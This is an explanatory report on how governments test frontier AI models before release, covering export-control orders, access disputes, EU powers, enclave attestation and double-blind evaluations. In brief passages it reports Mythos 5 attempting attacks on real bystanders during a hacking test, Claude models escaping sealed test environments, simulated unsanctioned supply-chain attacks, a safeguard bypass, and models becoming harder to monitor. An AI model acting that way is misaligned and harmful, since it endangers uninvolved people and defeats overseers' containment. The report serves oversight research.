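Export controls usually work through published rules that say which goods need a licence and for which destinations. With an "is informed" letter, Commerce instead privately tells one company in writing that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in covering every foreign person in the world.

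Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second ground an odd choice, because Commerce applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant.

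The regulations define a foreign person broadly enough to include foreign governments and their agencies, so the institute in the running example would need the developer to obtain a licence. An "is informed" letter therefore does not formally ban the test, but Commerce's rules allow up to 90 days for a licence decision, and the institute may have only two weeks before the model's release. The institute might also not know why it had lost access, because these letters are confidential. The June order became public because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

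The order also applied inside the United States. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague, the law treats this as sending the designs to France. The institute therefore could not avoid the order by flying its staff to the developer's headquarters.

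Moving the model abroad beforehand might not help either. Commerce also required a licence for "in-country transfers", which are changes in the user or use of a controlled item within one foreign country. Even if the developer had already placed the weights in a data centre in the institute's country, letting the institute use them could still require a US licence.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

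When the institute sends a prompt to a model in the United States, the weights stay there and only text comes back. Lawyers disagree about whether the developer has exported anything.

The US Commerce Department's own past statements are the main evidence that it lacks power over remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, the department's export-control bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule it added that a foreigner does not receive a technology merely by being able to see it. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown points out that such a bill would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had that power.

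One argument for Commerce's position is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts that this risk makes access an export, and compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner that version is not a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers and even more so for the institute, because 1,000 answers would be far too few to copy a frontier model.

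Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also suggested that a particular answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. Harvard Law Review replies that Commerce restricted the models, not individual answers, and did not say which controlled items it was worried about. A future order could be more precise, and it would be especially likely to affect safety tests. The institute deliberately asks for instructions that would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, which most customers never do, and a model that fails the test will supply them.

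The critics seem to have the better argument about prompts and answers. Their argument is much weaker for weights, since Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreigner access to the weights probably does release technology. An institute that persuades a developer to send weights to a government machine is therefore protected from orders to a cloud company, but it gives American export officials a clearer legal basis for stopping the transfer.

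The courts have not helped testers much so far. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Even a successful lawsuit would probably come too late for a test that must finish before a release date.

### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic says they are one model with two levels of safeguards, and only vetted users can use Mythos, the more permissive version. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before the launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before release, and that comparable American organisations did get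 access.

AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the model's safeguards would have hidden much of what the institute wanted to measure.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI, Politico reported on 24 September. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that the White House asked "because they're American companies" and that it had treated every new frontier model the same way.

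However, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the report, and it has not publicly said whether the White House was the reason. It said only that it was working with the government to give more domestic and international partners access. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September, and describes the work in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Either the policy was less uniform than the official suggested, or American testers had already finished with that model.

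The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies and the White House did not immediately comment.

AISI's later publications confirm that at least some access returned. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before their release. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that these included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. So Anthropic gave AISI early access to the successor of the model it had withheld, in the form most useful for testing. The newest model in the study was code-named DERWENT, and AISI did not disclose its developer.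 A day earlier, AISI had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of whether models can break into a well-defended simulated company network. These results are weaker evidence of early access, because AISI could have obtained the model after its release.

### Why the United States might want to test first

A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed those flaws. If American agencies receive it first, they can look for and repair weaknesses in American power grids and banks before anyone else has the model. Every additional tester also adds people and computers that a spy might steal access from. Both concerns are reasonable even when the tester is a close ally.

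In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests in Britain, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulated repetitions the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The accident may have strengthened the case for excluding foreign testers, but it is a poor argument for excluding them in particular, because Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests meant to be sealed off.

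Some people think the motive is broader. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a network of foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. That is only his opinion, but it shows how a government could use safety testing as a bargaining chip in an unrelated dispute.

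Allied testing also benefits the United States, because American users get the safeguards it improves. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI's findings have led Anthropic to change its defences. The article adds that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

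The June case somewhat supports the argument for more testers. Anthropic, the two governments and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and an Amazon researcher still found a bypass that worried the White House. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, which weakens the example, but different testers do try different attacks.

The security argument is a better reason to give American agencies a head start than to exclude AISI. The agencies could test a model for a week before AISI received it, or both could test it at the same time and share their findings. But if the American review lasts until the release date, a head start also excludes AISI, which cannot shorten the review.

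### Voluntary access and the EU's legal power

After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory.

The European Union has a law of this kind. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it wants to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever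 is higher.

Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used it publicly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it did not get Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not hold the Article 92 power, so its experience is weak evidence of how well the article would work, but it suggests that European bodies were still negotiating for access a month after the power took effect.

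The article also does not fully fit the running example. The AI Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the European market, so a developer could argue that the Commission must wait for release. A developer that offered a model only to American organisations could argue that the Act did not apply. These arguments would be weaker for Mythos 5.1, because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could reasonably claim the right to examine the model without its extra safeguards.

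If the Commission made such a demand and Commerce responded with an "is informed" letter, the developer would have to break one law or the other. A cloud company might face the same choice when an American warrant conflicts with European rules. The developer would almost certainly obey American law. Wilful violations of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the managers who would have to authorise the test mostly live in the United States. The European penalty would be a fine, and the developer could argue that it was not at fault.

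The Commission has a stronger threat, because Article 93 allows it to require a developer to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. This gives a developer that wants European customers a reason to ask Washington for an exemption. But the threat no longer works when the host state has already cut those customers off. Between 12 June and 30 June nobody in Europe could use Fable 5, so a European ban would have taken nothing more from Anthropic.

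A legal right is more useful against an informal request like the one in September. The White House had not issued an export order to keep new models from AISI, so a company with a legal duty to provide them could have said it had no choice. The administration would then have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order against an ally, which might have led to publicity and lawsuits. A British access law might have prevented the gap in September, but probably not the one in June.

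### An order in the middle of a test

Suppose the institute has arranged the most secure test it can. Its prompts are encrypted, the model runs inside an enclave, and the chip sends signed reports of what software is running. The institute has sent 400 of its 1,000 prompts when the developer receives a letter like Anthropic's and ends the test. If the developer refused, the host state could switch off the machine.

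Encryption still keeps the 400 prompts secret, and attestation still helps the institute show which software answered them. Neither can provide the other 600 answers or force the host state to let the test continue.

The institute can prepare for this by sending its prompts in random order and collecting the answers as they arrive. If the test is stopped after 400 answers and 28 of them are harmful, the institute can estimate that the full test would have found about 70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 51 to 89. This is just enough to support a public warning if the threshold for one is more than 50 harmful answers. If the institute had sent all the pathogen prompts first, it would have learned little or nothing about power stations.

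The evaluating government can also test models whose weights are already public, because no government can recall every copy. For closed models, the best protection is a political agreement made in advance. The evaluating government could ask the host state to permanently exempt its institute from any future order, much as Commerce listed trusted partners on 26 June. Breaking that promise would harm relations with an ally, which might deter a casual interruption. But unless the host state's law protected the exemption, the department that granted it could withdraw it with another letter.

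## How a remote machine proves what it is running

Even if nobody interrupts the test, the institute has only the host's word for which software produced the answers. The host could have loaded a different model, or run the right program with an extra line that saves the prompts. Attestation lets the institute check remotely what software is running before it sends anything secret, and the developer can do the same before sending its weights.

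Suppose the institute and the developer have agreed on a test program that loads the model, runs the 1,000 prompts and scores the answers. The host starts this program in an enclave. For work of this size, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

### Factory keys and encrypted memory

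The chip maker burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. On NVIDIA's H100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, only one small security processor can access the secret key, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Each time the H100 starts, it derives a second key, called the attestation key, and signs it with the factory key. It then uses the attestation key to sign the reports that distant users receive.

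When the host starts a confidential virtual machine, the processor generates a new encryption key for it. A circuit on the processor uses the key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt it when it returns. No software on the machine can read the key, so the host's administrators can copy the contents of the memory but can't decrypt them. They can still see which parts of memory the virtual machine uses and when, which sometimes reveals a little about the data.

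Encryption would protect a malicious program just as well as the intended one, so the institute also needs to know which program the enclave is running.

### Measuring software before it starts

A computer starts in layers. A small piece of code that the chip maker has fixed in the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, and the operating system loads the test program. In a measured start, each layer computes a hash of the next one before running it. The chip combines these hashes in a register, a small store that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

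new value = H(old value, H(next component))

H is the hash function. A real one is too complicated to compute by hand, so suppose every file has a three-digit hash, and the chip computes each new value by multiplying the old one by 7, adding the hash of the next component and keeping the last three digits. Now suppose the host adds a line of code to the operating system to copy the prompts to a log.

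| Component | Hash of agreed file | Register | Hash after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 733 | 617 | 190 | 074 |
| Test program | 268 | **587** | 268 | **786** |

The institute expects 587 and receives 786, so it withholds its prompts. The test program has not changed, but its hash is combined with a different earlier value. The altered operating system cannot remove the evidence, because the firmware recorded the system's hash before the system started running.

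The host could cheat in this toy version by also changing the test program until its hash was 069, which would bring the register back to 587. That would take about 1,000 attempts. Real systems often use a hash function called SHA-384, which has so many possible values (a 116-digit number) that nobody could find a match by trial and error.

The final value covers only what the designers chose to measure. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks gaps in coverage may be the most likely way for such a system to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem, which a single unmeasured setting can cause, in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. In the example, a setting that makes the model's filters stricter could be in a file that nobody hashed, and the register would still show 587.

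The weights usually arrive after the enclave has started, so the test program has to hash them as it loads them and include the hash in its report. If other software compresses or converts the weights after the program hashes them, the hash may not match the numbers the model uses.

### Checking the report

The institute and the enclave then go through the following exchange:

1. The institute sends a random number that it has never used before.
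2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
3. The processor puts the random number, the measurements, its firmware version and the enclave's public key into a report, and signs it with the attestation key.
4. The institute checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root certificate. NVIDIA's chain has five certificates.
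5. The institute checks that the chip maker has not revoked any of the certificates, and compares every measurement with the value it expects.
6. If everything matches, the institute uses the enclave's public key to send the key that unlocks its prompts.

The random number proves that the report is fresh. Without it, the host could replay last month's report from an honest machine. The public key has to be inside the signed report because otherwise the host could pass on a genuine report with a key of its own and read whatever the institute sent back. The institute also has to reject reports from machines running outdated firmware with known flaws, and from enclaves in debug mode, which lets outsiders look inside.

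The developer follows the same steps before it releases the key to its weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, recommends that a key-management service check the report and release the key automatically. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the guide warns that the company could technically get around the rules and use the key itself. An institute that worries about its host should therefore keep the key on its own computers, even though checking reports correctly takes some engineering skill.

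The check took about 1.2 seconds for an Intel virtual machine with one NVIDIA H200 when Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues measured it (*ENCLAVEX*, 2026). It would take somewhat longer in practice, because they ran everything on one machine to avoid network delays and skipped one signature check that did not work on their pre-production system.

Every step depends on the chip maker's root certificate and the secret keys beneath it, which together form the root of trust. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can sign a valid report for any software without having the chip.

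### From source code to an expected value

The institute must also confirm that 587 is the right value. The developer could publish the test program's source code, compile it into a file that a computer can run, and announce the measurement of that file. A matching report would then prove that the host ran the developer's file. But the developer could have added an instruction during compilation that sends the prompts to the developer, and the published source code would not show it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if any one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance.

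A reproducible build solves this problem. The institute and the developer each compile the same source code on their own computers and compare the resulting files. If the files are bit-for-bit identical, the institute can read the source code and calculate the expected measurement itself instead of relying on the value the developer announced.

Getting identical files is difficult because a compiler may insert the date, or a build script may download a newer version of a library. Other tools then usually package the program with the files it needs and turn the package into an image that the enclave can load. Every step has to give the same result each time, so the two sides have to fix the exact version of every tool and library in advance.

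If they can't manage this, they can use analysis software to compare the compiled file with the source code, or ask a third party to build it. Gloria Z mentions GitHub Actions, an automated build service, as a common choice. Microsoft owns GitHub, so an institute that used it while testing an American model on an American cloud would have to trust another American company.

A reproducible build can still contain a hidden flaw if both sides use the same compromised tool. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a 2016 conference talk showing that some tools for building enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have added malicious code. They recommend keeping the program in the enclave as small as possible, which also gives the institute less code to read.

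### Joining a processor to a graphics chip

Language models run mostly on graphics chips, which have their own memory outside the processor's enclave. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with the H100. The company has published few details, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out much of the design by modifying the open parts of NVIDIA's software, recording the messages it exchanged with the chip, and comparing them with the company's patents.

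When the system starts, NVIDIA's driver software in the confidential virtual machine and a controller on the graphics chip agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The host controls the wiring between them, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights and prompts before placing them in shared memory. The graphics chip collects them from there and decrypts them. The data is readable inside the chip, but the hardware blocks the host from accessing the protected region.

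The graphics chip has its own factory key and signs its own report, which covers its firmware and shows whether confidential mode is on. Software in the virtual machine should check this report before it releases any weights or prompts to the chip, and send the result to the institute. Without that result, the institute would know that the processor was protected but not whether the model ran on a protected graphics chip. The expected measurements and the list of revoked certificates come from NVIDIA's online services, so the institute depends on NVIDIA for these as well as for the keys.

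Gu and colleagues found conflicting evidence about which of two security processors inside the chip produces the attestation report. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the protected area. They are probably right, but the uncertainty shows how little an outside government can check about the hardware.

### Large models and slowdowns

A large model does not fit on one graphics chip. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. On NVIDIA's H100 generation, a customer who wanted several chips in confidential mode had to use a whole connected group of them. The newer Blackwell generation lets a host divide a machine into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight chips, and encrypts the traffic between chips.

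This is enough for some very large models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 397 billion parameters on eight B200 chips. Together, the eight chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, which would hold 1.4 trillion parameters at one byte each but leave little memory for running the model. A larger model would have to be compressed or spread over several machines. Spreading it is harder in confidential mode, which blocks the direct route between a graphics chip and the network, so the data has to pass through each machine's processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the model down.

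Using a group of chips also leaves a gap in the attestation. A program on the host's side sets up the connections between the chips, and the customer cannot attest this program or the routes it chooses (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*). Encryption limits what the host could learn by rerouting the traffic, but the institute would still be relying on software it cannot check.

Confidential mode makes models slower, and measurements of the slowdown vary widely. All of those below come from companies that sell confidential computing or from groups that include them.

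| Source | Set-up | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, of the vendor Confidential.ai | Eight B200s, 229 billion parameters, tuned software | About 3%, but 14% when answers are short |
| The same | One B200, 8 billion parameters, standard software | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang, of the vendor Phala Network | B300, 26 to 35 billion parameters, heavy load | 13–28% |
| Schambach and colleagues, of TU Dresden and two companies | One H200, 8 billion parameters | 35–63%, least when handling many requests at once |

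Most of the difference seems to come from software. The graphics chip calculates almost as fast as usual, but messages between it and the processor take longer. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the chip took about 12 millionths of a second longer in confidential mode. In a simplified model that sent about 180 commands for every word or part of a word, each step took 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Yin and Wang reduced a loss of 21 per cent to 9 per cent by changing one setting.

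Even the worse figures would be acceptable to the institute. At a 39 per cent loss of speed, a test that normally takes ten hours would take about sixteen, which still fits easily into a two-week window.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge combined these steps into a complete procedure for safety tests. They assumed that the developer would not share its model's weights, that the auditor would show its test only to a regulator, and that neither would trust the company running the machines.

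The procedure has three stages:

- **Preparation.** The developer can load its full model into an enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions. The developer can skip this stage if the full model fits.
- **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check a new enclave and send it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It then publishes the overall score in a public log, with an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
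- **Use.** When the developer later offers the model to customers, it runs it in another enclave. This enclave looks up the audit in the log, hashes the model it has received and shuts down if the hashes differ. Each customer receives an attestation that connects the answer to the model and its score.

In the paper's outline of the audit code, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the text says that the attestation covers all three. This is probably a slip, but an institute that copied the outline would leave the host free to change the reported number of harmful answers from 70 to 50.

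The protocol is meant to withstand attackers who intercept network traffic, control the host's software or have physical access to the machine. It does not protect against a host that stops the test, and everyone has to trust the maker of the secure hardware. In the prototype, that maker was Amazon, whose cloud also hosted the test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But every extra enclave would hold the weights and the prompts, so an attacker would need to break only one enclave to leak them.

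The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the researchers had compressed to four bits per weight. It used ordinary processors because Amazon's enclaves did not support graphics chips. The team sent 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarizing news articles) and ToxicChat (checking for toxic replies). They repeated the tests without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, and again with an uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

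| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries on XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave made the model only about 10 per cent slower, but it roughly doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from running the model without a graphics chip. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this figure matches the cost of the processor without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip.

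If the institute's 1,000 prompts each produced an answer of 300 tokens, the prototype would need about 45 hours and $17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the graphics chip. The institute could easily spare the time and money. The bigger problem was that the model had to be very small, but the confidential graphics chips of 2026 have largely removed this limit.

Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation of the full model, but the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU. Some of that gap may be because the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. Still, if an institute expects a result close to its threshold for a public warning, it should test the version that the company will release.

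### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation is a report, signed with a genuine chip's key, that a particular piece of software started in an enclave. If the hardware works as described and the key has never left the chip, the host cannot read the prompts or alter the answers inside the enclave. This protection may not hold against a host with physical access to the machine or a government that can command the chip maker.

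The attested code may be faulty. A program with a faulty grader has the same hash every time it runs, so its attestation will be valid every time. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between proving that a program produced a certain output and knowing that the program does what its user wanted. Suppose the institute's grader counts an answer as harmful only if it contains a complete recipe, so it finds 40 harmful answers where a human expert would find 70. The attestation would correctly show that the agreed program counted 40, and the institute would not issue its warning.

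Attestation also cannot show that the prompts measure danger well. If all 1,000 are in English, they may miss what the model would reveal in another language. A model that fails to help with a task in one attempt might succeed with better tools and a week to work.

Finally, the developer may release a different model from the one that was tested. Comparing hashes of the weights could expose this, but each attestation covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z notes that a host can run another model in a second virtual machine on the same hardware, and the first machine's attestation would not reveal it.

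The third stage of Attestable Audits deals with this problem, but only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves too. This may be realistic, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run some AI services in enclaves to protect their users' privacy. But the slowdown would matter much more to the developer than to the institute, because it would affect every customer's request and not just 1,000 prompts.

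## Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

In the running example, the institute and the developer each have a secret they can't take back once the other side has seen it. The developer's weights were very expensive to produce, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) add in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive. The institute's test is no longer useful if its 1,000 prompts end up in the developer's training data.

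On an ordinary machine, one side has to risk exposing its secrets, and it is usually the institute. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) reviews existing methods and finds them especially weak at protecting evaluators' secrets.

In a double-blind evaluation, the tester does not see the model's weights and the developer does not see the test prompts. Both sides encrypt their secrets and send them to the same enclave, which runs the test and outputs only the result they agreed to release.

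### Two secrets in one enclave

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a customer from the company that owns the machine, but a double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how this works with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two balances, announces whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire reads the program, checks the chip's signed report that the enclave is running it, and only then sends a balance, so neither has to trust the other.

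On an ordinary operating system, an administrator could log in remotely and change the program after the chip had signed its report. An enclave's operating system therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its applications can send out little or nothing.

A model test is harder than the millionaires' problem because some of the code is secret as well. Inference code reveals how the developer built its model, and grading code may reveal what the institute is looking for. But if the institute can't read the developer's code, it can't tell whether that code will copy the prompts and send them out.

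Trask and colleagues propose checking hidden code against an agreed allow-list of functions. An inference program is built from elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that open-source libraries like PyTorch supply. Only the way the developer combines them is secret. The developer can therefore hide parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only functions on the list. The list includes calculations but excludes anything that could send data over a network. The institute can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

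This is a clever way to protect secrecy, but it does much less for integrity, although Trask and colleagues think it can give each side confidence in both. A more cautious version of the model uses the same additions and multiplications as the real one, so the allow-list would accept either. Hidden code might be able to turn 20 of the 70 harmful answers into refusals using only permitted arithmetic.

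### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, free software that lets one organisation run calculations on another's data without seeing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a double-blind test that OpenMined tried out in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's prompts.

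The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Sending the files to the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. Some of them asked for a simpler sign that the system was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser.

### The 2026 pilot

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google announced a test with real secrets on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model released the year before. A leak of its weights would have hurt Google, but probably much less than a leak of the company's newest model.

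Two organisations tested it. The first was the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and their suppliers had agreed to keep them confidential. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers. Its staff then graded the answers outside the enclave, so no attestation covers the grades.

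The second tester was a government body, Singapore AISI. This is the Digital Trust Centre, which works with the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It wrote its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues describe AVERI's test in some detail but Singapore's in little more than a sentence.

Their procedure has seven steps:

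1. The developer and the tester agree to work together. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, and the tester prepares the prompts and testing code.
2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. That side can turn the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise on. With a standard interface they can skip this step.
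5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with secret passages blacked out.
6. Each side receives the other's code, with confirmation that the hidden passages use only functions on the allow-list, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they chose when they submitted it.

In the pilot, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. If the institute in the running example announces 70 harmful answers in a test like this, the developer can't look at them to dispute the grading or fix the problem unless the institute reveals some of its prompts.

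Requiring both sides to approve all code protects each from hidden tricks, but it also gives each a veto. A developer that wanted to delay an awkward test could keep asking questions about the institute's code until the two-week window closed. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than hardware speed does.

The hardware was a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor in confidential mode and one NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google supplied the weights uncompressed, so the testers apparently had the full model, whereas Schnabl and colleagues used a reduced one in their prototype. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5 per cent, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article, but report no measurement of their own. A frontier model would need many such machines working together, a setup they plan to try next.

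Their paper doesn't report any scores, how many prompts either tester sent, how many answers were harmful or how long the tests took. It is evidence that separate organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, but not evidence of whether Gemini is safe. It would have been useful to send some less sensitive prompts through both the enclave and Google's ordinary interface and compare the answers.

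In the United States, the standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that use PySyft, and it expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### What Singapore had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the pilot's security.

First, the enclave contained some proprietary Google code that the testers could neither read nor check against the allow-list, because running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. The pilot therefore did not fully test the allow-list, the most original part of the design. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted it. The paper does not say whether anyone told Singapore.

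Unread code can leak secrets by accident. For example, the outside audit of WhatsApp's private AI service found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta has since fixed, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). In the pilot, Google's model server communicated with the rest of the program through a channel inside the machine. This may have kept the unread code away from the network, but the paper doesn't say that it did.

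The second problem was the enclave's operating system, Google's Confidential Space. Trask and colleagues describe reproducible builds as part of their method, but outsiders can't reproduce this system because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Outsiders have validated the build process, and the source code and expected measurements are public. Singapore could therefore read the code and compare the machine's measurement with the published one, but it could not work out the correct measurement itself.

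Finally, in the pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report for a Google operating system running on a Google machine. In principle, each participant can check the chip's evidence without relying on a central service, and the paper recommends this.

| Role in Singapore's test | Who held it | What Singapore took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google | The weights were the same as in the public product |
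| Author of the inference code | Google | The unread parts did not copy prompts or change answers |
| Host | Google | Nobody tampered with the machine or turned it off |
| Supplier of the operating system | Google | The published measurement matched the published source code |
| Signer and verifier of the attestation | Google | The report was genuine |
| Chip makers | Intel and NVIDIA | The hardware worked and its keys were secret |
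| Supplier of the coordinating software | OpenMined | Little, since anyone can read the code |

Even the last row is not quite independent of Google, which helped fund PySyft in its early years. Half of the paper's 30 authors list a Google affiliation and only one lists Singapore's institute, so the published account comes largely from the people who built and hosted the test. They deserve credit for describing the gaps openly.

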